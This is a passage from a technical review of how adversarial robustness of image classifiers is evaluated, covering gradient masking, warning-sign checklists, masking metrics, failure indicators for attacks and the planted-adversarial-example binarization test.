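| ViT-Tiny, ConjMask and LogitReg | 71.24 | 43.15 | 14.59 | 15.91 |

ConjMask on ResNet-18 scores about 33 points higher than TRADES under the two cross-entropy attacks. But the DLR attack found errors within the same budget on almost every image tested, so ConjMask's true robust accuracy on those images is at most 1.28%.

Zhang and colleagues say that ConjMask isn't meant as a comprehensive defence and that they did not run the full AutoAttack. They interpret the gap between the losses as a sign that robustness has several "channels", of which ConjMask changes one. They add that the network has no test-time mechanism that obfuscates the gradient. But training can mask the gradient without such a mechanism, as it does in the FGSM-trained networks.

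Saturation is a likely cause, because cross-entropy depends on the scale of the logits and DLR doesn't. Adding LogitReg, which should make the logits smaller, roughly halved ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoPGD with cross-entropy. The code also leaves the network in evaluation mode during training, which is unusual, and Zhang and colleagues kept it that way because the effect was weaker otherwise. In that mode, batch normalisation uses stored averages instead of rescaling each batch, which may let the logits grow. ViT-Tiny normally uses a kind of normalisation that works the same way in both modes, and it has by far the smallest gap between the two losses. However, a much larger share of its pixels was masked, which could also explain the smaller gap. Running AutoPGD again with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000 would test the saturation explanation directly.

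The results with LogitReg are harder to judge. Its 43.29% under DLR on ResNet-18 is close to the TRADES figure, but results from the three attacks differ by up to 26 points on the LogitReg network, compared with at most two on the TRADES network. PGD and AutoPGD with cross-entropy use the same loss and number of steps (20), so the whole difference between 62.71% and 36.92% comes from how they choose those steps, which means at least one of the searches was far from finished.

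The separate columns also don't show how many images survive every attack. AutoPGD broke 63.08% of images with cross-entropy and 56.71% with DLR. Depending on how much these groups overlap, between 0% and 36.92% of images survive both. The attack suite therefore establishes an upper bound of 36.92%, and counting survivors image by image could lower it without any new attack.

The evaluation protocol lists three more attacks for the end of training, including Square-100. Square Attack needs no gradient, so it could expose masking that defeats all the other attacks. The 100 presumably refers to the number of queries, which would be a fiftieth of the 5,000 that AutoAttack allows. Each query tests one random change, and the attack keeps the changes that help, so 100 queries allow only a limited search over 3,072 pixel values. Any error the attack found would be conclusive, but finding none would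 be very weak evidence of robustness.

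## Warning signs of gradient masking and their errors

The ConjMask networks looked robust until a different loss exposed them. An evaluator who doesn't know which attack to try next would like to detect masking from simpler comparisons. Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest it:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
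- An attack with an unlimited budget succeeds on fewer than 100% of images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds errors where the gradient attack found none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack succeed more often.

They warned that the list might not cover every case of masked gradients.

Some attack results are suspicious because they conflict with how true robust accuracy must behave. For example, a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can. If PGD leaves 70% accuracy and a transfer attack leaves 50% on the same images with the same budget, PGD must have missed errors on at least 20% of the images. The opposite result doesn't show that PGD found every error. If PGD leaves 50% and the transfer attack leaves 70%, true robust accuracy could still be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

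Many papers wrongly treat the absence of a warning sign as evidence that gradients are not masked. For example, *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* lists the opposites of two signs as properties that indicate unmasked gradients. One of these is that iterative attacks outperform single-step ones.

Gomes ran several of these tests on 25 CIFAR-10 networks and judged six of them to be masked. The table shows percentage accuracy for four of the six (the last four rows) and three others. The last two rows are published defences. SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates the slope of the loss from the model's outputs for small random changes. Gradient clipping limits the size of the weight updates during training.

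| Training | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, unlimited | SPSA, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD at 8/255 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
| PGD at 16/255 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 33.0 |
| FGSM at 16/255 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0 | 11.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
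| Feature scattering | 71.5 | 67.5 | 61.5 | 0.0 | 67.0 | 39.0 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 76.0 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 4.0 | 73.0 | 39.0 |

### Single-step attacks that beat iterative ones

An iterative attack can correct its direction after each step, so it should do at least as well as a single-step attack. Athalye and colleagues suggest that an iterative attack that does worse is probably stuck at a local optimum. An evaluator can compare the two by running FGSM and PGD with the same budget.

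Poor attack settings can produce a false sign of gradient masking. Ten PGD steps of 0.5/255 move a pixel by at most 5/255, so FGSM, with its full 8/255 step, could succeed more often than PGD even if the gradient is not masked.

The more serious problem is that learned masking usually produces the opposite result. FGSM didn't beat PGD on any of the 25 networks. The FGSM-trained network passes this test by a huge margin because it learned during training to defeat a single step. Gomes therefore treats a large gap in PGD's favour as a warning too. But the ordinary network, which has no defence, also shows a gap of 43 points. A large gap means one full-length step is a poor attack on the network, and doesn't show whether PGD has missed anything.

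### Black-box attacks that beat white-box ones

To check for this sign, evaluators compare PGD with a black-box attack, either a transfer attack or one that uses only the model's outputs. If the black-box attack succeeds more often, that is good evidence that PGD missed errors, provided the white-box attack was strong. For example, SPSA easily beats FGSM, a single-step white-box attack, on the ordinary network, even though PGD works well there.

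In Gomes's results, SPSA beat PGD at 8/255 on three networks. Two were the published defences that he judged to be masked. The difference on these was only half a point, although AutoAttack showed that PGD had missed errors on 28.5% and 34.5% of images. The largest difference, two points, was on the network trained with PGD at 16/255, which he did not judge to be masked. The SPSA figures are all whole percentages, which suggests that he ran SPSA on only 100 images, so differences this small mean little.

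SPSA also did much worse than PGD on the network trained with gradient clipping. The network kept 41.0% accuracy under SPSA and 11.5% under PGD, so it passes the test for masking, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. A black-box attack can reveal masking only if it is stronger than the gradient-based attack that masking has weakened.

*Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) treats its network's high accuracy under transfer attacks, between 81.6% and 91.5%, as a sign that the network doesn't mask gradients. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) more cautiously interprets high white-box accuracy combined with fair black-box accuracy as a mixture of masking and real improvement. Even this interpretation assumes that the black-box attack is strong enough to measure the real improvement.

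### Unlimited attacks that fall short of 100%

True robust accuracy is zero here, as it is in the unmasked control for patch attacks, so if the model still classifies any attacked image correctly, the attack is faulty. Pintor and colleagues later automated this check.

Even a limited attack budget can put a known upper limit on accuracy. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 128/255 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that image a single label, so its accuracy on a balanced test set with ten classes can't exceed 10%.

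Removing the projection from PGD may not remove the limit on the perturbation, because a pixel still can't move further than the number of steps times the step size. An attack with too few steps will therefore fail this test even on a model with a good gradient. But if PGD starts from a random point within an unlimited budget, the image is mostly noise before any gradient is computed. The model will then mislabel most images, so a masked model can pass.

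Only one of the six masked networks in Gomes's experiments failed the unbounded-attack test, keeping 4.0% accuracy while the other five dropped to zero. A gradient that misleads the attack near the original image may become useful further away, so success without a perturbation limit is weak evidence that the attack works within 8/255.

### Random sampling that finds missed errors

For this test, Athalye and colleagues suggest drawing at least 100,000 random points within the budget. If any of them causes an error on an image that PGD failed to break, PGD has missed an adversarial example.

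Finding no errors is very weak evidence, because random perturbations are so much less effective than chosen ones. Take a linear classifier with $n$ inputs whose weights all have size $w$. FGSM lowers its margin by $\varepsilon w n$. A perturbation drawn uniformly from the allowed range changes the margin by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation

$$\varepsilon w \sqrt{n/3}$$

The FGSM change is therefore $\sqrt{3n}$ standard deviations, or 96 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values. The most harmful of 100,000 random draws typically reaches about 4.3 standard deviations, or 4.5% of the FGSM change. Random sampling would find an error only if FGSM needed less than about a twentieth of the budget to cause one.

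Randomised models can also produce false warning signs. If a model mislabels an unchanged image in 0.1% of runs, 100,000 queries will produce about 100 errors even if the perturbations have no effect. The evaluator has to rerun each apparent adversarial example before counting it.

### Larger budgets that bring no more success

Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so true robust accuracy can't rise as the perturbation budget grows. Athalye and colleagues expect a significantly larger budget to give a significantly higher attack success rate. Evaluators usually plot accuracy against the budget and look for a curve that rises or flattens out.

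A larger budget should not raise accuracy, but the FGSM-trained network's accuracy under FGSM rose from 77.0% to 88.5% when the budget doubled. Its accuracy under PGD was already zero, where a flat curve is not a warning sign. A curve can also flatten because the evaluator raised the budget without increasing the step size or the number of steps.

How far accuracy falls is more informative than whether it falls. When the budget doubled, PGD lowered the accuracy of the feature-scattering network by 6 points and that of the interpolation network by 3.5. The other nine published defences that Gomes tested lost between 26 and 34 points. The two masked networks pass a test that only requires accuracy to fall, but they stand out when compared with similar networks.

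### A completed checklist

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training*, proposed a defence called MAN and ran all five tests on it. MAN adds a second network that estimates, for each image, how to convert the labels an attack produces back into the correct ones. They trained the two networks together on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, MAN's accuracy was 82.72% on clean images and, under the five tests, as follows:

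| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD with 1 step | 76.81% |
| PGD with 40 steps | 44.83% |
| PGD transferred from an adversarially trained network | 70.13% |
| AutoAttack transferred from the same network | 67.30% |
| PGD with an effectively unlimited budget | 0% |
| 100,000 random points around each image that survived PGD | No errors found |
| PGD with 40 steps at 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255 | 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12% |

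Zhou and colleagues conclude that their method does not use gradient masking. PGD broke almost half of the images that the model had originally labelled correctly, so the gradient is not useless everywhere, but it could still mislead the attack on some of the remaining images.

The single-step result may not be a fair comparison. Their PGD attacks used steps of 0.007, and one step of that size covers only 22% of the 8/255 budget. This would explain why the single-step attack lowered accuracy by only about six points, while full-length FGSM lowered the accuracy of Gomes's PGD-trained network by 31. If the single step did use the whole budget, its weakness would be a reason to suspect learned masking.

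The transfer attacks would have exposed masking only if they had reduced accuracy below PGD's 44.83%, but accuracy stayed far higher. The random search could find only errors that need a tiny part of the budget, for the reason given above.

Accuracy does fall as the budget grows, but Zhou and colleagues give no figures for an ordinary adversarially trained network at the larger budgets. When the budget doubled, MAN kept 59% of its accuracy under PGD, while the nine published defences above kept between 23% and 58%. The networks differ too much for this comparison to prove anything, but the result is not reassuring.

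In their other results, AutoAttack lowered MAN's accuracy to 39.43%, from 44.83% under PGD, so PGD had missed errors on at least 5% of images, which the checklist did not reveal. Ordinary adversarial training gave 42.38% accuracy under PGD and 39.01% under AutoAttack. MAN's advantage therefore shrank from 2.45 points to 0.42, less than the standard deviation of either AutoAttack figure.

The gap was much larger for attacks under the $\ell_2$ norm. MAN kept 43.17% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack but only 10.63% under DDN, another gradient attack, at the same stated budget. The Carlini-Wagner attack therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 32% of images, although it reduced the accuracy of a model trained with ordinary adversarial training to 0.00%.

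The second network doesn't fully explain this. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same design with TRADES, accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack was only 1.46%, so the masking seems to depend on training as well as architecture. None of the five tests used an $\ell_2$ attack, and passing under one norm doesn't imply passing under another.

### Noise that passes the checklist

Randomised defences can pass all five tests because a noisy gradient weakens PGD without stopping it. Attacks with many steps still succeed more often than single-step attacks, and success rates still rise with the perturbation budget.

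Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, looked for a counterexample in a defence called parametric noise injection. It adds random noise to a network's weights or to the outputs of its layers, and training learns how strong the noise should be:

$$\tilde v_i = v_i + \alpha_i \eta$$

Here $v_i$ is a weight or output, $\eta$ is Gaussian noise scaled to the spread of those values, and $\alpha_i$ is the learned strength.

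They adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes. They then ran PGD with 10 steps and five restarts, first with one random draw per gradient and then with EOT, which averaged the gradient over 25 draws. The table shows percentage accuracy at 4/255 for three of the five noisy versions.

| Network | FGSM | FGSM with EOT | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
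| No noise | 61.72 | – | 50.94 | – |
| Noisy weights, one strength per layer | 71.24 | 60.64 | 60.60 | 44.50 |
| Noisy weights, one strength per weight | 72.42 | 62.86 | 63.40 | 48.00 |
| Noisy outputs, one strength per layer | 67.32 | 56.90 | 55.12 | 42.64 |

For the second row, the noise appeared to add almost 10 points under PGD. With EOT, the noisy network was more than six points worse than the one without noise. All five noisy versions showed this reversal under PGD. Three transformer networks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes showed it too, though the effect was smaller and the attack averaged only five draws. For these networks, the noise appeared to add about 3 to 4 points but actually removed about one.

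The noisy network in the second row was also more accurate on clean images, 82.02% against 78.12%. That would fit if the noise also weakened the attack during training, so that the network learned from easier examples, as with thermometer encoding.

The counterexample is incomplete because Popovic and colleagues didn't show directly that their own networks pass the checklist. They didn't run the five tests on them, and relied instead on the paper that introduced the defence. They also used five restarts, which gave the noisy networks five chances to misclassify an input by chance, a risk the network without noise didn't face. This may explain some of the apparent harm, but it doesn't explain the difference between PGD with and without EOT, because both used five restarts, so the masking is still clear.

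They recommend adding expectation over transformation (EOT) to the tests, but warn that even this won't detect every case of gradient masking. For example, it would not have helped with MAN, which isn't random.

### Checks in recent papers

Some recent papers replace the five tests with a simpler one, running PGD for longer to see whether accuracy keeps falling. In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) did this for a method that trains on both new adversarial examples and ones saved from the previous pass through the data. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52.23% after 40 steps and 52.10% after 1,000. Using 20 restarts instead of one lowered it to 51.82%. They conclude that the attack is "free from issues of gradient obfuscation".

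A plateau shows only that more steps of the same attack find no more errors. PGD on a fully saturated network, for example, gives a perfect plateau. In the paper's main experiments, on a version of the network that was trained for longer, accuracy was 52.97% under PGD with five restarts, 50.89% under an attack using a margin loss and 49.79% under AutoAttack. Changing the loss therefore exposed errors that extra steps would probably have missed.

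The conclusion may still be roughly right, though a comparison with plain TRADES supports it better than the plateau does. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of plain TRADES by a similar amount, from 51.72% to 48.84%, so the new method doesn't seem to mask the gradient much more than TRADES does.

Another argument is that a defence avoids obfuscation because every part of it is differentiable, but FGSM-trained networks are also differentiable and can still mask gradients. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the argument to motivate the design of A3, a module that scales down a network's internal activations by amounts that depend on the image. They replaced a top-$k$ selection, like the one in k-winners-take-all, with a smooth mask to reduce the risk of obfuscated gradients.

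Their own ablation shows how much the choice of attack matters. The table gives the percentage accuracy of adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. CW denotes PGD with the margin loss.

| Network | PGD, 20 steps | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the module | 49.12 | 48.19 | 44.28 |
| Trained with it, module off at test time | 51.56 | 51.62 | 46.72 |
| Trained with it, module on | 58.66 | 52.33 | 47.28 |

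The module and its training add 9.5 points under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack, and most of those 3.0 points remain when the module is off. Switching the module on adds 7.1 points under PGD, 0.7 under CW and 0.6 under AutoAttack, so nearly all the benefit of running it disappears when the attack doesn't rely on cross-entropy alone.

The scale of the logits may be responsible. The module sits near the end of the network and shrinks the activations. With it, the network's average confidence in its correct predictions on clean images was 71.49%, compared with 84.35% without it. Smaller logits can weaken cross-entropy PGD, as happens with strong label smoothing, but they don't affect the margin loss in this way. Multiplying the logits by a constant before computing the cross-entropy would test this. Gonçalves and colleagues published the AutoAttack results alongside the others, so readers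 can see that the real gain is about three points.

### Measuring masking by degree

A pass-or-fail test can't show whether one network masks its gradient more than another, so Gomes proposed numerical measures that take less computation than a strong attack.

The FGSM-PGD cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two attacks' perturbations, averaged over images. If both attacks push every pixel to the edge of its range, the similarity is $1 - 2d$, where $d$ is the share of pixels they push in opposite directions. A value of 0.72 then means they disagree on 14% of pixels, and a value near zero means they disagree on about half. PGD collinearity is the average cosine between the perturbations at consecutive PGD iterations, so it is low when the attack keeps changing direction.

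Linearisation error compares the predicted class's logit $z$ at a perturbed image $x'$ with the straight-line prediction $\hat z$ from the original image:

$$\frac{|\hat z(x') - z(x')|}{|z(x')|}$$

Gomes also measured the length of the loss gradient and whether it points in the same direction at the image as at the nearest boundary. The boundary measure performed worst, perhaps because it relies on another attack to find the boundary. The table shows the other four measures and how many percentage points higher accuracy was under FGSM and PGD than under AutoAttack.

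| Training | FGSM excess | PGD excess | FGSM-PGD cosine | PGD collinearity | Linearisation error | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 3.85 | 0.068 |
| FGSM at 16/255 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 11.28 | 0.742 |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0 | 11.5 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 4.63 | 0.101 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 37.0 | 34.5 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.97 | 0.022 |
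| Feature scattering | 32.5 | 28.5 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.01 | 0.021 |
| PGD at 8/255 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.020 |

Gomes recommends the two cosine measures because they correlate strongly with the gap between FGSM and stronger attacks. But the measures are designed in a way that makes them close to a measure of that gap, since two attacks that choose similar perturbations will usually have similar success rates. Evaluators rarely rely on FGSM alone, so they mostly need to know how much PGD has missed.

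The measures are poor at predicting whether PGD will miss errors. PGD found every error on the FGSM-trained network, which has one of the worst cosine scores, but missed errors on more than a quarter of the images for the two published defences, whose scores are moderate. The ordinary network scores as badly as the FGSM-trained one, although it has no defence that could mask its gradients. A low score is a reason to distrust a single-step attack, but a moderate score doesn't show that PGD is reliable.

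Two of the measures also depend on the offset or scale of the logits, which don't affect the classifier's decisions. Adding 1,000 to every logit makes the linearisation error almost vanish, and rescaling the logits changes the length of the gradient. Gomes treats a long gradient as a sign of masking, but masking by saturation makes the gradient almost zero. Gradient length also misses the masking in models trained with feature scattering, because their gradients are nearly the same length as those of PGD-trained models.

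Gomes notes that scores also vary with the architecture, so evaluators need to compare against a robust network of the same design. With such a reference, the cosine measures flag both published defences, since the other nine networks score at least 0.65 for FGSM-PGD similarity. These measures are therefore useful for choosing which networks to attack harder.

### Diagnostics from the attack's path

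Recording the loss, gradient and predicted label after every step of an attack gives the evaluator more information than the final result alone. Warning signs include a loss that never rises and a gradient that keeps reversing. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) tested whether such records can distinguish weaker networks from stronger ones.

He trained three small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28×28 greyscale pictures of clothing. One was trained normally and the other two on PGD examples with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. He then recorded a 20-step PGD attack on 3,000 correctly classified images per network.

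The average loss rose quickly on the ordinary network. It rose slowly on the other two, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule contrasts this small difference with the two networks' robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2, which was 8.35% for the network trained at 0.1 and 68.24% for the one trained at 0.2. He concludes that loss curves don't reliably measure robustness.

However, he recorded those loss curves at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks had 72.98% and 75.26% robust accuracy. One would expect similar losses from networks that are about equally robust to the attack. To test the claim, he would have to compare the curves at 0.2.

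Gradient alignment, the cosine between the gradients at successive steps, differed between the two networks, although the paper's abstract describes the patterns as similar. At the first step it averaged 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2, so the network that looks stronger had the less stable gradient. That would be grounds to suspect masking, by the reasoning behind Gomes's collinearity measure.

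Durgule instead takes it as evidence that robustness doesn't require a stable gradient. Either reading could be true, because he measured robustness only with 20-step PGD and three restarts. If the gradient of the network trained at 0.2 is misleading, its measured robustness of 68.24% may be too high. Testing that network with a black-box attack or AutoAttack would help decide between them.

He found the number of steps before the first error more informative. It clearly separates the ordinary network, which usually failed at once, from the other two. It can't add much to the comparison between those two at a budget of 0.1, since about 85% and 89% of the images they had labelled correctly survived the stronger version of the attack. The count is more useful for checking whether the attack had time to finish. If images are still failing at steps 18, 19 and 20, more steps would probably cause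 errors on others.

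## Testing the attack with failure indicators and planted adversarial examples

An attack may fail because of the evaluator's mistakes. It may have stopped too early, targeted the wrong model, or found an adversarial example and then discarded it. Carlini and colleagues published advice on avoiding such mistakes in 2019, but Pintor and colleagues report that researchers still overestimated the robustness of 13 later defences. Pintor's team therefore wrote software that automatically checks for six known failures.

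Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues test the attack more directly in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). They modify the defended model so that it is guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the budget, then check whether the attack finds one.

### Six indicators of a failed attack

| Indicator | Fires when | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient at the original image is exactly zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA, or logits in place of a saturated softmax |
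| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes shift the loss by an average of 10% or more | EOT |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later point that isn't one | Return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps brought at least 1% of the total improvement | More steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The result fools the model used for the attack but not the real one | Attack every component of the defence |
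| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

Evaluators check for missing gradients and unstable losses on ten random images before the main attack, since either problem would make the full run useless. They then attack all the images, look for discarded successes, incomplete runs and failed transfers, and repeat the attack where they find any. If the attack still fails, they remove the perturbation budget and rerun it on ten images.

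The checks on ten images report a failure after a single alarm. But a sample this small can easily miss a rarer problem. If the gradient vanishes on 5% of images, a random sample of ten will include none of them 60% of the time.

### Missing gradients and unstable losses

The gradient check flags the distilled network, whose softmax is fully saturated. It can miss partial saturation because it only flags gradients that are exactly zero. If rounding removes only the true label's term, the attack may follow a wrong gradient without triggering the check.

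For unstable losses, Pintor and colleagues compute

$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

where $L_0$ is the loss at the image and $L_1, \dots, L_s$ are the losses at $s = 100$ random points within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.001. The average over ten images was 0.41 for k-winners-take-all and 1.00 for random input transformations. It was at most about 0.03 for the other seven models. Any threshold between 0.1 and 0.3 would have separated the two groups, although nine models are a small sample for setting a threshold.

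The measure also depends on the scale of the logits. For a confident two-class network with a logit gap of $\Delta$, the cross-entropy loss is about $e^{-\Delta}$, so $V$ is roughly the average change in $\Delta$. If the random points change the gap by 0.002, $V$ is about 0.002. Multiplying every logit by 100 raises $V$ to about 0.2, above the threshold, without changing any of the network's decisions.

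Anyone who reimplements this check should also recalibrate it, because the paper's pseudocode draws the random points from a small cube instead of a ball. For a CIFAR-10 image, these points typically lie about 0.016 from the original, sixteen times the radius given in the text.

### Successes that the software throws away

PGD can reach an adversarial example and then leave it. In the one-direction example used above to explain single-step training, the margin at a share $t$ of the budget was $0.2 - 1.3t + 1.4t^2$. Suppose PGD takes steps of half the budget. Its first step reaches $t = 0.5$, where the margin is −0.1 and the model makes an error. The slope there is slightly positive, so the next step returns to the original image at $t = 0$. The attack keeps alternating between these two points, and after 50 steps it is back at the original image, having visited the adversarial example 25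 times.

Software that returns only the last point will report this image as robust. Pintor and colleagues found this flaw in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. AutoAttack had a related problem in transfer attacks. If it found no error on the substitute model, it returned the original image, which had little chance of fooling the target.

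An attack can greatly overstate robustness if it discards adversarial examples it has found. MalConv, a network that detects Windows malware, had 26% robust accuracy on 100 programs under the original attack, and the indicator for discarded successes fired on 12%. If that 12% is a share of all the programs, returning the best point found would lower robust accuracy to 14% with no extra attack steps. The evaluator can also find these cases by recording the first step at which the label changes, as Durgule did.

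If a model is randomised, attack software that saves the best point it finds can record a chance error as a success. For example, if the model mislabels an image in 2% of runs whatever the attacker does, 50 attack steps will produce at least one error 64% of the time. The evaluator therefore needs to run the model on the saved image again.

### Attacks that stop too early

The convergence check uses the best loss found so far. If the attack is trying to lower a loss, let $b_i$ be the lowest value it has reached by step $i$, with $b_0$ the value at the start. For a run of $n$ steps, the indicator measures how much of the total improvement came in the last ten:

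$$D(x) = \frac{b_{n-10} - b_n}{b_0 - b_n}$$

If the best loss falls from 2.00 at the start to 0.52 after 90 steps and 0.50 after 100, then $D$ is $0.02/1.50$, or 1.3%, and the indicator fires. In a ten-step run, the last ten steps are the whole run, so $D$ is 1 and the indicator fires whenever the attack improves the loss at all.

This check can miss slow progress. Suppose the improvement grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. After 1,000 steps, the last ten account for 0.15% of the total improvement, well below the threshold, but another 9,000 steps would increase the total by a third. The check also misses an attack that never moves, because its loss is flat; on the distilled network, $D$ was zero.

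### Four repaired evaluations

The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for four of the defences that Pintor and colleagues attacked again, measured on 100 images each. The repaired attack includes the fixes chosen using the indicators.

| Defence | Original attack | AutoPGD, cross-entropy | AutoPGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
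| Deep neural rejection | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |

Pang and colleagues' ensemble-diversity defence combines several networks trained to differ from one another. The original evaluation used ten PGD steps of 0.003, which move a pixel by at most 0.030, so the attack couldn't reach the perturbation limit of 0.031. Running 100 steps lowered accuracy from 48% to 0%.

"Turning a weakness into a strength" and deep neural rejection both try to detect adversarial examples. The first measures how much the classifier's decision changes around an image, and the second adds a class for inputs it rejects. The original evaluations used the raw gradient instead of its sign, so a small gradient produced small steps. With a step size of 0.01, for example, a gradient entry of 0.001 moves a pixel by only 0.0005 in 50 steps.

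Restoring the normalisation and doubling the steps to 100 were enough against "Turning a weakness into a strength", though the experiment covered only one of the defence's several detectors. Some attacks on deep neural rejection left the true class but ended in the rejection class, which counts as a success for the defence. The repaired attack ran for longer and steered away from that class.

Das and colleagues evaluated a JPEG compression defence by attacking the network without the compression step. They used DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Its images end just past the decision boundary, so compression can easily push them back. In the repeated evaluation, 78% of the images fooled the network without compression but not the full model. Pintor and colleagues then used BPDA to attack the full model, and kept increasing its confidence in the wrong label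 after the first error. This reduced accuracy to 1%. Their version also included a layer, taken from another defence, that makes gradients misleading, so these figures don't describe compression alone.

For every defence in the table except JPEG compression, running AutoPGD with both losses and keeping the lower accuracy would have worked almost as well as repairing the attack. The indicators help more when the gradient is missing or noisy. On k-winners-take-all, for example, AutoPGD left 28% accuracy and the repaired attack left 9%. Two indicators still fired after that repair, which was correct because the stronger attack in *On Adaptive Attacks* had left less than 1%.

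Other researchers had already broken most of the defences, and many of the repairs followed their attacks. The experiments therefore show that the indicators would have signalled a problem, but not that an evaluator who didn't know about those earlier attacks could have fixed it. The exception is deep neural rejection, which nobody had broken before and which several of its own inventors helped to break here.

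No indicator fired on two networks chosen as examples of sound evaluations: an ordinary one with 0% accuracy under PGD and an adversarially trained one with 48%. None fired on a linear detector of Android malware either. The detector's accuracy was 58% when the attacker could add five objects to an app and 0% when the attacker could add 25. A linear model's gradient is the same everywhere, so there is little reason to doubt the 58% figure.

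### Robust models that survive an attack without a budget

Pintor and colleagues also ran AutoPGD on six published models that were supposed to be robust. The indicator for unconstrained attacks fired on all six, and they conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable.

Five of the models had 47% to 65% accuracy at 8/255, and the unconstrained attack failed on two to five of the ten images tested. Those failures reveal a flaw in the search, but the published accuracy depends on how well the search works within 8/255, and an attack that gets stuck far from the original image can still work well near it.

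The indicator makes this more likely because its pseudocode removes the budget by skipping the projection step, which also keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Without that step, the attack can produce inputs that aren't valid images, where the network's gradient may be useless.

Zimmermann and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the indicators paper, say that only adversarial training and its variants have "stood the test of time". One of these five models was trained with a variant they cite. For all five, the alarm probably points to a problem with the unconstrained search more than to a large error at 8/255.

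The alarm seems justified for the sixth model, by Stutz and colleagues. It had 90% accuracy under both losses, and the unconstrained attack failed on all ten images. Training makes the network less confident as a perturbation grows, so that the defence can reject uncertain inputs. Far from the image the predictions may be almost uniform, which would leave the attack little gradient to follow.

An evaluator could test both explanations by repeating the unconstrained attack with valid pixel values and larger steps. If the attack then succeeds, its original settings caused the earlier alarm. The evaluator would still need to run a different attack at 8/255 to check the published figure.

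Pintor and colleagues point out that an attack may still have failed even if none of the six indicators triggers. The feature-scattering network that Gomes tested would have passed the checks for missing gradients and unconstrained failure, although PGD missed many errors on it at 8/255.

### Planting an adversarial example

The binarization test keeps the whole search inside the budget. Zimmermann and colleagues keep every layer of the defended network except the last, and replace the last layer with one that has two classes. For each test image, the procedure is:

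1. Draw random points inside the allowed region, usually 999 of them, and label them class 0 together with the original image.
2. Draw a point on the edge of the region, usually just one, and label it class 1.
3. Run all the points through the network up to its last hidden layer and record the features.
4. Train a linear layer, the readout, to separate the two classes perfectly.
5. Run the original attack on the network with its new readout, starting from the original image.

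The edge point is a planted adversarial example, because it lies within the budget and the new model gives it a different label from the original image. If the attack finds no point of class 1, it has missed an error that certainly exists. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds.

A linear readout can usually isolate one point from a thousand because the features have hundreds of dimensions. If it can't, the evaluator skips the image. Zimmermann and colleagues skipped only a few images, all with one randomised defence. They also rescale the readout so that its logits have the same range as the original ones. Otherwise the new layer could remove the saturation that had weakened the attack.

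For example, suppose the attacker can change two pixels by up to 1, and the network's features are simply those two changes. The inner points go up to 0.95 in each direction, and the planted example is at (1, 1). The readout adds the two numbers and assigns class 1 if the sum is above 1.9. The gradient points straight at (1, 1), so PGD succeeds. If the network rounded both numbers before adding them, the gradient would be zero and PGD would fail. Because the planted example is known to exist, the evaluator would know that the attack was at fault.

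### The random-search baseline

If almost any attack would pass the test, passing it is little evidence that an attack is strong. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also try 400 random points, half from inside the allowed region and half from its corners. A good attack should do much better than this random search.

Moving the decision boundary towards the planted example makes the test harder. In the two-pixel model, 400 random points from inside the square have a 39% chance of including an error when the threshold is 1.9. If the threshold moves 99.9% of the way from 1.9 to 2, that chance falls to about one in two million. PGD reaches the corner in both cases. The experiments used the 99.9% setting.

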